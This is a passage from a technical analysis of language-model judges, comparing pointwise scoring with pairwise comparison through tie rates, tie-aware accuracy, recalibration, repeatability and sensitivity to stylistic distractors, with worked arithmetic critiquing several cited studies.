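Some of the ties may be fair, because two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions and were often alike. But the reference labels tied on 16.1% of pairs, so at most about a quarter of the judge's ties could match a reference tie.

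Results also depend heavily on which responses are in the set. Landesberg had a fifth response to each prompt, from Llama 3.3 70B, which was told to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge still separated the other four just as poorly. Anyone testing a judge for best-of-n selection should use candidates as similar to each other as the ones it will score in practice.

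### Tie-aware accuracy

The judge's 67.6% accuracy counts only the pairs it managed to order. Someone who uses the scores has to do something with the rest, and if they toss a coin, they get half of them right. Let t be the tie rate and a the accuracy on untied pairs. The overall accuracy is then

A = a(1 − t) + t/2

which is the same as ½ + (1 − t)(a − ½). Ties shrink the judge's advantage over guessing in proportion to their number. For the main study, A = 0.676 × 0.335 + 0.3325, or about 56%. Two-thirds of the advantage over a coin toss has gone.

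Fewer ties raise A only if the judge does better than chance on the newly ordered pairs. For Llama 3 8B, one of the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the longer scale cut the tie rate from 42.8% to 22.9% but raised A only from 53.9% to 54.1%.

Girrbach and colleagues object that breaking ties at random inflates a judge's score. A judge that orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, and ties on the other half, scores 65%. That is the right number for selection, because it is how often the user ends up with the better response. But the score doesn't distinguish this judge from one that never ties and is right 65% of the time. A judge that never ties gives the user no way to tell its good decisions from its bad ones. The judge with ties is right on 80% of the pairs it orders, and the user can send the rest to a better judge.

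### The same pairs, scored and compared

If the judge could tell responses apart but its scores didn't show it, asking for a direct comparison should help. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 named as the judge for both formats:

| Result on the 7,000 pairs (%) | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 60.5 | 80.6 |
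| Recovery | 21.1 | 61.2 |

The formula gives a tie-aware accuracy of 60.1% for the pointwise judge and 79.9% for the pairwise judge. The small differences from the paper's figures probably come from pairs with equal reference labels. If the pairwise judge had kept the pointwise accuracy of 75.2% and only cut its ties to 3.9%, its tie-aware accuracy would have been 74.2%. By this estimate, fewer ties account for about 14 points of the 20-point gain.

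The pointwise scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose reference labels differed. The pairwise judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, well above chance.

Recovery isn't separate evidence from accuracy here. With two candidates, a judge that picks the better one with probability A recovers 2A − 1 of the possible gain, provided A doesn't depend on the gap between them. This formula gives 21.0% and 61.2%, so the paper seems to have calculated recovery from accuracy. But the pairwise judge was more accurate on large gaps (94.1%) than on small ones (66.3%), so weighting each pair by its gap should give a recovery above 61.2%.

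The pairwise prompt told the judge that it must choose and allowed a tie only if the responses were "truly indistinguishable". The pointwise prompt asked for a bare integer and gave the judge no reason to separate close answers. Some of the drop in ties may come from the instruction to choose, and an expected-value read-out might have broken many of the pointwise ties without comparing responses. The pairs also included 500 easy ones, each matching an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one.

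### When comparing did worse

The paper's appendix contains a smaller test with the opposite result. The judge again chose among four responses, but Landesberg counted the tokens each method used. Pointwise scoring took four calls per prompt. Comparing every pair took six. A third version used four of the six comparisons, to bring its token use closer to that of pointwise scoring.

| Judge | Method | Recovery (%) | Tokens |
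|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, 100 prompts | Pointwise | 26.2 | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 100 prompts | All six comparisons | 12.3 | 478,549 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 100 prompts | Four comparisons | 14.5 | similar to pointwise |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Pointwise | 79.8 | 180,389 |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | All six comparisons | 68.6 | 370,950 |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Four comparisons | 73.2 | similar to pointwise |

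Comparing every pair used more than twice as many tokens and selected worse responses with both judges. Six calls were also too few to show each pair in both orders, so position bias could have distorted the results.

These samples are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. In the main study, which used 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for recovery was about 2 points either way. It would be roughly 16 points either way with 100 prompts and roughly 25 with 40. Both methods were tested on the same prompts, so the comparison between them is more precise than these intervals suggest, but differences of 14 and 11 points could still be due to chance. Four comparisons also did better than six with both judges, which is odd.

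In another best-of-four test in the paper, comparison had a recovery of 51.3%, against 20.7% for separate scores. Landesberg calls this test exploratory because it reused existing comparisons on 3,741 prompts, and almost none of those prompts had comparisons for all six pairs.

### Doubts about the reference labels

GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain in the main study and 80% in the token-counted test, although it scored four responses to each Chatbot Arena prompt in both. The small sample of 40 prompts can't explain a gap that large.

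The origin of the data may explain this. Landesberg takes the reference labels from an earlier release and doesn't say who or what produced them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses. In that paper, GPT-5 supplied the reference labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. Landesberg and Narayan also say that GPT-5 couldn't run at temperature 0, the setting the later paper gives for GPT-5 as a judge.

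If GPT-5 produced the labels, the main study measures agreement with another language model, not with people. It would also be strange for two sets of GPT-5 scores to correlate so weakly, so the stored judge scores may be GPT-4.1 nano's. When Landesberg tested that model against GPT-5.2, the correlation was 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main study's 0.47 and 0.27, though recovery was only 2%.

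This is a conjecture from the published numbers, but Landesberg states that GPT-5 was the judge throughout. The conjecture matters most for the 7,000 pairs. If the pointwise scores came from the small model and the comparisons from GPT-5, part of the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% came from using a better judge. The token-counted test ran both formats on each judge, so despite its size, it is the safer guide to the effect of the format.

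The point about prompt averages holds whichever model gave the scores, because it follows from the arithmetic. Selection was poor even though the overall correlation was 0.47.

### Other judges and other data

Landesberg also had five named judges score the responses to 500 of the prompts. The tie-aware accuracy column is calculated from the paper's figures using the formula above.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties (%) | Accuracy on untied pairs (%) | Tie-aware accuracy (%) | Recovery (%) |
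|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7 | 77.7 | 61.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 57.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 18.6 |

For every judge, the within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation, and recovery was within 6 points of the within-prompt correlation, as expected in the ideal case. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate judge on pairs where it gave the two responses different scores. GPT-5.2 still selected much better responses, because it gave tied scores to a quarter of pairs, while Claude tied three-fifths. GPT-5.2's lead may be partly an artefact, since a judge closely related to the model that wrote the labels would probably agree with them more.

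In a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, it doesn't matter who wrote the labels, because each answer is either correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, so knowing which problems were hard raised the overall correlation less. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

Pointwise selection can also work well. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidates per prompt, it tied on 19.4% of pairs and recovered 86.7% of the possible gain. It did worst in the pilot that came closest to ordinary use, in which GPT-4.1 mini chose among four samples from the same model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but 69.4% of pairs tied and it recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts and took its reference labels from GPT-5.2, so the exact figure is unreliable.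 But samples from one model tend to be more alike than benchmark candidates, which makes ties more likely.

All the Chatbot Arena results also come from a judge that writes a single integer without explaining it. On 500 prompts, averaging five repeated scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the newly broken ties evidently added little information about which response was better. (These accuracy figures aren't comparable with the 31.6% for the full set.)

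### Why recalibration doesn't improve selection

If a judge's scores are too high, a developer can correct them with a small set of reference labels, usually by isotonic regression. This method finds the rising step function that best converts judge scores into reference scores. It might convert an 85 to 0.70 and a 90 to 0.82.

This kind of recalibration can correct the level of the scores, but it can't improve their order. If y₁ scores above y₂ before the correction, it can't score below y₂ afterwards, and two responses that both got an 85 will both get 0.70. Where the step function is flat, recalibration creates new ties. Averaged over the five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

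The correction can change the order only if it uses information besides the score. When Landesberg added response length, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7. Landesberg argues that length helps recovery mechanically by breaking ties, but doesn't break them in line with quality. But a tie-breaker unrelated to quality does no better than the coin toss it replaces, so it's more likely that length carried a little information. Suppose a judge ties on 60% of pairs and is right on 70% of the others, so that A is 58%. If a tie-breaker settles all the ties with 52% accuracy, A rises to 59.2%, but accuracy on untied pairs falls from 70% to 59.2% because it now includes the hard pairs that were tied.

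Recalibration does help compare whole models. Landesberg and Narayan used it to estimate the average quality of five model configurations from GPT-4.1 nano's scores. When the correction included response length, it raised the share of configuration pairs in the right order from 90.9% to 94.4% across their tests. The 95% confidence intervals around the averages never contained the true value without recalibration, but did about 95% of the time with recalibration and a method that allowed for its uncertainty.

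When all the models answer the same prompts, the prompt averages cancel in model comparison as they do in best-of-n selection, so the difference between two models' average scores is the average difference between their residuals. A high overall correlation is therefore poor evidence for either use if it comes from agreement about which prompts are hard. This limits Landesberg's conclusion that overall correlation is often a suitable check for comparing models, while within-prompt measures matter for selection. Model comparison is still easier than selection because it averages the residual differences over thousands of prompts, so a weak signal can be detected despite the noise, whereas best-of-n selection has to decide each prompt separately.

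### When scores and comparisons disagree

Without reference labels, one can still check whether a judge's separate scores agree with its own comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, did this on 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. Each judge scored the responses separately from 1 to 5 and also compared them in both orders, with a tie recorded if the two verdicts differed. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs that meet any of these conditions:

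- One response has the higher score, but the comparison favours the other.
- One response has the higher score, but the comparison is a tie.
- The scores are equal, but the comparison favours one response.

Wang, Song and colleagues reduced the ratio for Llama 3.1 70B from 23.3% to 14.9% by asking for scores on a 100-point scale and taking the expected value. Most of the improvement came from using an expected value, since a simpler version in the style of G-Eval already reduced the ratio to 15.8%. For GPT-4o, their method reduced it from 28.0% to 22.6%.

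Only the first condition is a contradiction. A judge that gives two good answers a 4 and then prefers the second when it sees them together hasn't contradicted itself, because the 1–5 scale was too coarse to record the difference. Part of the 23.3% therefore comes from the coarse scale. The paper doesn't report the three conditions separately, but contradictions made up at most 23.3% of pairs with the written scores and at most 14.9% with the new ones.

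A lower ratio doesn't prove that the scores contain more information either. Suppose that 40 of 100 pairs have equal scores, and the comparison picks a winner in 30 of them and ties in 10. Those pairs contribute 30 conflicts. If we break the equal scores by tossing a coin, on average 15 of the 30 will agree with the comparison by chance, and the 10 pairs that were tied under both methods will become conflicts. The count falls from 30 to an average of 25, although the coin tosses add no information about the responses.

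There was probably some real gain in this case. For Llama 3.1 70B, the new scores were closer to the human-checked reference than the old ones in 51.8% of cases on the 5-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale. That is a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the drop in the conflict ratio.

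## Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

The usual case for direct comparison rests on three claims:

1. A judge makes fewer random errors when it compares two responses than when it scores each one separately.
2. This reduction in noise is worth more than the lost detail, since a comparison only names a winner while a score can take many values.
3. The extra judge calls are affordable.

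If any one of them fails, scoring may be the better choice.

### Errors per answer in people

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, split at random between two versions of a task. In the scoring version, participants gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher value, such as the older person.

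To compare the two versions, the researchers converted the numbers into choices. Guessing 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next counted as choosing the second person as older, and equal guesses counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had true answers. For the other two, on taglines and search results, "error" means the share of choices on which participants disagreed with one another.

The same six researchers presented the experiments again in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), but the figures for several tasks are different and they don't explain why. The table shows both sets of errors and the median time per task from 2014.

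| Task | Error in 2014, comparing / scoring (%) | Error in 2015, comparing / scoring (%) | Time, comparing / scoring (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 / 18 | 6 / 17 | 98 / 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 / 17 | 13 / 17 | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 / 46 | 17 / 20 | 84 / 305 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 / 31 | 20 / 29 | 66 / 134 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40 / 46 | 40 / 42 | 144 / 525 |
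| Relevance of search results | 22 / 27 | 31 / 35 | 105 / 185 |
| Quality of product taglines | 29 / 31 | 44 / 42 | 251 / 342 |

The result for distances between cities is the most striking in the 2014 paper and the least certain, because the advantage of comparing is 29 percentage points in one version and 3 in the other. Both papers report that averaging five people's estimates produced a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true distances, which means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That fits the older figure better, although a few wild guesses could distort an average even if most people ordered the cities well.

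Without that task, comparing reduced errors by 2 to 12 points in the 2014 figures. In the 2015 figures, the effect ranged from a reduction of 11 points to an increase of 2. The increase was on taglines, the task most like judging a model's writing. Comparisons are therefore less noisy for most of these tasks, but how much less depends heavily on what people are judging.

Comparing was also faster on every task. (The 2015 paper changes two of the times, to 316 seconds for comparing spelling and 144 for scoring distances, but comparing is still faster.) However, these times are for the whole task, and a participant who scores every item may give more answers than one who picks a winner from each pair. For example, if ten photographs made five pairs, the times for ages would be about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per score.

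### Why comparing can beat subtracting scores

In theory, scores should never do worse than comparisons. A comparison can be worked out from two scores by seeing which is higher, and processing data can't add information to it (the data processing inequality), so a comparison made this way can't contain more information than the scores.

The argument that asking for comparisons is pointless holds only if people compare two items by scoring each in their heads and picking the higher score. Shah and colleagues conclude from the error rates that people don't compare this way. Someone looking at two circles can see that one is slightly larger without estimating the area of either. Estimating each area separately introduces two errors, and both affect the difference between the estimates. People may also become stricter or more lenient as they work through a list, which affects two scores given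 at different times but not a single choice between two items.

The scoring version wasn't strictly pointwise either. In the tagline task, for example, participants saw ten taglines for the same product and could check each score against the others. People who saw only one tagline might have given less consistent scores. A language-model judge that scores each response in a separate call can't check its scores this way, but it doesn't get tired or change its standards between calls.

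### What a winner is worth compared with a score

Even if comparisons are less noisy, each one gives at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 100 can give more than six. To weigh noise against information, Shah and colleagues model both comparisons and scores. Suppose there are d items with unknown qualities w, and people answer n questions in total.

- A score for item i is wᵢ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c.
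- A comparison of items i and j favours i if wᵢ − wⱼ plus noise with standard deviation σ is positive. This is Thurstone's model.

With scoring, each item gets n/d scores. The average of k independent scores has an error variance of σ_c²/k, so the mean squared error per item is

σ_c² · d/n

With comparisons, if every pair comes up equally often and n is large enough, the error of the best possible method in the worst case lies between two bounds:

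0.0008κ · σ² · d/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) · σ² · d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and B limits how far any item's quality can be from the average.

The error for scores and both bounds for comparisons contain the same factor, d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves all three. **Which method is better therefore depends on the noise relative to the spread in quality, not on the number of items or answers.** Comparisons don't necessarily fall behind on large problems, even though each one provides little information.

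The constants are too loose to show how much less noisy comparisons have to be for comparing to be better. If B and σ are both 1, κ is about 0.022. The bounds then guarantee that comparing is better only if the noise in scores is more than 100 times the noise in comparisons, and that scoring is better only if the noise in scores is less than about 1/240 of the noise in comparisons. Any realistic case lies between these limits, where the theorem doesn't show which method is better. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

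They also tested the combined answers of five people on the three tasks that allowed it. Comparisons gave a better order than scores each time, with rank correlations of 0.277 against 0.129 for spelling, 0.547 against 0.085 for distances, and 0.513 against 0.304 for piano notes. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the actual distances and pitches. For spelling, where the two methods were about equally noisy, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was well within the margin of error.

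The test of actual values gave comparisons an advantage, because the researchers rescaled all the estimates so that the highest and lowest matched the true ones, and comparisons alone can't provide that range.

### The same number of calls

A fair test of comparing against scoring should give each the same budget, because averaging repeated scores reduces noise. Suppose that response A is better than response B by 0.5 points, and that every score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so A gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.5/1.41), or about 64%. If the judge scores each response three times and the developer averages the scores, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the probability rises to about 73%.

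Scoring four responses three times each takes 12 calls, the same number as judging all six pairs in both orders. A developer who can run all 12 pairwise calls should therefore measure pairwise judging against the 73%, not the 64%.

Suppose comparing doesn't reduce noise. In each call, the judge forms a fresh, noisy impression of both responses and names the one that seems better. A single verdict on A and B is then right 64% of the time. Asking again in the other order and tossing a coin when the verdicts differ still gives 64%, since 0.64² + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.64. The second call can cancel position bias, but by itself it doesn't make the decision more accurate.

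The other pairs help because A's results against C and D also provide evidence about how A compares with B. If C and D are both halfway between A and B in quality, and the developer ranks the four responses by their number of wins, A finishes ahead of B about 71% of the time (with a coin toss for ties). That is almost as reliable as scoring, so comparing would be more reliable with even a small reduction in noise.

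However, 12 comparisons cost more than 12 scoring calls, because the judge reads 24 responses instead of 12. If the responses are much longer than the prompt and the grading instructions, a developer who pays by the token could get close to six scores per response for the same money as the comparisons. With six, the 73% rises to 81%. To match that, comparisons would need about a third less noise than the difference between two single scores.

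Developers can leave out some pairs. Shah and colleagues prove that comparing every item with one central item is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse because small errors accumulate between the two ends.

These calculations assume that the noise is random and differs from call to call. Suppose the judge always gives B an extra 0.7 points for its bullet points, so that B appears better by 0.2. A then gets the higher score 44% of the time with one score each, 40% when averaging three scores each and 8% when averaging a hundred. **Averaging reduces random noise but not systematic error, so it can make the judge favour the worse response more often.** Switching to comparisons doesn't help if the judge also favours bullet points when it sees both responses.

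### Translators who worked in both formats

Professional translators judged the same texts in both formats for Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The texts were machine translations of news articles, from Chinese to English and from English to German. Each translation went to the same three translators in three formats:

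- In the pointwise format, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error, with its type and whether it was major or minor. The errors determined the score.
- In side-by-side marking, they saw two translations and marked the errors in both.
- In side-by-side ranking, they saw two translations and only said which was better, and whether it was much better, or that they were about the same.

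The researchers paired translation systems of similar quality to make the task hard. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the translators agreed on which translation in a pair was better. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Language pair | One at a time | Side-by-side marking | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
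| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Comparison does improve agreement, as Song and colleagues conclude, but choosing a winner improved it by only 0.02 for one language pair and less than 0.01 for the other. The only large gain came from marking errors in both German translations while viewing them together. This method gives each translation its own score, but the score is not pointwise because the other translation is in view.

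The gain probably came from translators marking errors more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it the same way 27% of the time. When they saw both together, that rose to 68%. For German, it rose from 45% to 79%. With separate scoring, a system could therefore lose points for a mistake that the translator overlooked in the other system's translation.

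Consistency also improved between systems that the translators never saw side by side, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that judging outputs side by side made the translators more alert to errors in general. Familiarity may also have contributed, since the same people judged the same texts in every format.

The format mattered less for ranking whole systems, because all three formats gave stable rankings. Side-by-side ranking also cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. None of these measures shows which format was most accurate, since there was no independent record of which translation was better.

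### How often language-model judges repeat themselves

Comparison did better than scoring on Landesberg's matched pairs and worse in a smaller test, but neither result shows how often a language-model judge would give the same verdict if asked again.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested whether comparing is more reliable than scoring, using two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. The test had 29 questions, each with two good answers. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times, in shuffled order, and scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge's verdict differs from its most common verdict on that question.

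The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely by question. For half the questions it was at most 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while for 28% of questions it was above 20%. One question reached 56%; a rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some flips come from position bias rather than randomness, because the order of the answers changed between runs.

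The separate scores were nearly equal. Averaged over 50 runs, the two answers to a question differed by 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Across all questions, neither model's answers scored significantly higher than the other's. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose creates winners where there is no real difference in quality.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The significance test covers all the questions together, so it can miss real differences if each model gives the better answer to some of them. Single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points around their average, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores each has a standard error of about 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 is three times that. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to score the better one higher. Without human labels, there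 is no way to tell whether the differences found by comparing were real ones missed in the scoring.

The same figures suggest that comparing was more repeatable. If a judge scores each answer once, with noise of 0.6 and a true gap of 0.36, the scores will put the answers in the wrong order about 34% of the time. With a gap of 0.19, this rises to about 41%. These estimates are rough because they treat the scores as continuous, count half of any ties as errors and use one noise level for both judges. Still, both are more than twice the 13.6% flip rate for comparisons. That flip rate is a reason to repeat comparisons rather than replace them with single scores.

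Yagubyan also calculated how many repeats it takes to get a stable verdict. A single comparison matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 repeats to reach 90%.

Repeating a comparison can't remove the influence of the prompt or the choice of judge. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions. The majority verdict from 50 runs may therefore be very stable but still depend on the judge and the wording of the prompt.

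### Accuracy and consistency by format

A judge can be consistent because it always makes the same mistake, so it helps to measure accuracy on the same data. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, does this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as how formal or technical they are. For each response, language models wrote a prompt that makes it the best of the four. One prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention.

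Each prompt comes in three phrasings with the same meaning. A judge counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for every phrasing.

| Judge and method | Correct pairs (%) | Best of four found (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, listwise ranking | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, written score | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
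| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise ranking | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, written score | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of "yes" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, listwise ranking | 58.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |

The benchmark includes no language model prompted to compare two responses, so these results compare pointwise scoring with listwise ranking. For the two large models, listwise ranking was 12 to 15 points more accurate on pairs but much less consistent.

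Ties could explain the whole difference in accuracy. Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher, so every tie is an error. A listwise ranking has no ties, while written scores from 1 to 10 usually have many. If each tie earned half a point instead, a tie rate of 23% would close the gap for Qwen3, and 31% would close it for DeepSeek. The judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested on the same scale tied on 23% to 48% of pairs.

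The results for Qwen2.5 7B also suggest that how the score is obtained matters more than whether the model compares responses. The model got 43.8% of pairs right when it wrote out a score for each response, and 58.2% with listwise ranking. When Zhou and Li instead asked it whether each response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, it got 66.8% right, even though it still read only one response at a time.

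The consistency figures favour pointwise scoring for reasons unrelated to the quality of the judgments. A pointwise judge that gave all four responses a 7 for every phrasing would presumably count as perfectly consistent. A listwise judge has to choose one of 24 possible orders, and if it chose at random, it would give the same order three times in only 0.17% of cases. Zhou and Li also shuffle the responses before each listwise call, so position bias can change the ranking even if the new phrasing has no effect. The 1.6% for Qwen2.5 7B is still very low. Swapping two similar responses is enough to fail the test, but a judge with clear preferences should pass more often than that.

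The trained reward model, which also scores pointwise but almost never produces ties, had the best combination of accuracy and consistency.

### Which inconsistencies matter

Flip rates count every pair equally, but mistakes on some pairs do more harm than on others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) bases this argument on the Bradley-Terry model. If A's score exceeds B's by 0.1, the model gives A odds of about 1.1 to 1, so a judge can be expected to pick A on some runs and B on others. If A leads by 3, the odds are 20 to 1, and a verdict for B is strong evidence of an error. When a judge makes many comparisons per item, flips on close pairs mostly average out, and any that remain only swap items of similar quality in the ranking.

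Brocai and Becker tested this with six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on two collections of 200 texts each. In one, teachers had compared school texts by how easy they were for students to understand. In the other, people had graded student essays from 1 to 6. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders. The researchers then ranked the texts from each judge's verdicts and measured how well that ranking matched the human one.

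The clearest case is Gemma-3-4B, an open model that nearly always chose the first text when it was unsure. On the school texts, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Verdicts that changed with the order counted as ties, and Gemma's remaining verdicts, mostly on pairs far apart in quality, were enough to rank the texts.

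Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. The correlation was 0.25 for the closest quarter and 0.56 for all pairs. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant, but 12 results from six judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for the other two.

Cycles of preference made up 0.0% of the triples of texts for every judge. In most of the inconsistent triples, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C, which is reasonable if it can detect only the larger gap. Pointwise scoring guarantees that there are no cycles, but that would have made almost no difference for these judges once the results from both orders were combined.

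These results concern rankings of texts that vary widely in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the goal is to separate leading models of nearly equal ability. Close pairs also matter more in best-of-n selection when all the candidates are similar, because any gain must come from ordering them correctly. Yagubyan chose answers for their similar quality, so the 13.6% flip rate is a reason for caution in those uses, but it probably overstates how unstable a judge would be when sorting good answers from bad ones.

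## How each format responds to irrelevant features

One hypothesis is that small differences in style affect a judge's verdict more when it compares two responses than when it scores each separately. For example, if two correct answers to a tax question differ only in tone, a judge that scores them separately can give both a 9, but a judge that compares them may have no other basis for choosing.

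*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may prefer the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. The paper also cites psychological research in which people simplified complicated choices by relying on limited information. Hsee's dictionary experiment gives reason to doubt the idea, because comparing the dictionaries drew people's attention away from a superficial defect.

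Testing the hypothesis requires a distractor, which is a change to a response that leaves the judged criterion untouched. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, write p for the criterion and y_f for response y with distractor f added. Both versions are equally good on the criterion, so p(y) = p(y_f), and the judge is distracted if its evaluations of them differ:

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

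Whether a change is a distractor depends on the criterion. A confident tone is irrelevant to whether a text has three paragraphs, but it affects how persuasive the text is.

### Rewriting the losing response

Tripathi and colleagues tested three distractors: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and a flattering, overly agreeable manner. The judges were two small open models with 3 billion parameters and two large ones with about 70 billion. One of the two datasets was MT-Bench, with responses from six models. For each pair of responses and each format, the experiment had three steps:

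1. The judge evaluates the original pair, which shows which response it prefers.
2. Another model, o3-mini, rewrites the losing response in one of the three styles. Its instructions forbid it to change facts or figures, or to correct mistakes.
3. The judge evaluates the pair again. If it now prefers the rewritten response, its preference has flipped.

In the pairwise format, the judge could choose either response or a tie, and the researchers combined its probabilities from both response orders to reduce position bias. In the pointwise format, the judge scored each response from 1 to 7, and the researchers weighted the scores by probability. The table shows the share of preferences that flipped.

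| Judge | Assertive, scoring / comparing (%) | Wordy, scoring / comparing (%) | Flattering, scoring / comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 |

On average, preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared responses and 9% when they scored each response separately. The gap was large for every judge and every distractor, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

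Some of these flips may be reasonable. MT-Bench measures general quality, and a politer or more expert-sounding answer may be better. When o3-mini rewrites an answer by Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model, it may also make the prose more fluent. A control in which o3-mini paraphrased the response without adding a distractor would show how many flips come from rewriting alone. Still, both formats faced the same kinds of rewrites, so that doesn't easily explain why comparisons flipped almost four times as often.

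### Robust or just insensitive

The main objection to reading the 9% flip rate as a sign of robustness is that a judge whose scores rarely separate responses will also rarely flip. For example, a judge that gives every response a 7 never flips because it never prefers one response to another.

To make the objection precise, suppose that a judge's opinion of a response is q + w · s, where q is its quality on the criterion, s is the strength of some stylistic feature, and w is the weight the judge gives to that feature. The first response's lead over the second is then

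D = Δq + w · Δs

where Δ stands for the difference between the two responses. Comparison could flip more often for two reasons. It may increase w, so that style counts for more relative to quality. Or w may stay the same, and comparison may simply reveal small leads that disappear when the judge gives both responses the same score. Comparison is a worse judge in the first case. In the second it is a more sensitive one, and it will pick up slight differences in quality as well as in style. Landesberg's matched pairs showed that ties can hide real differences in quality.

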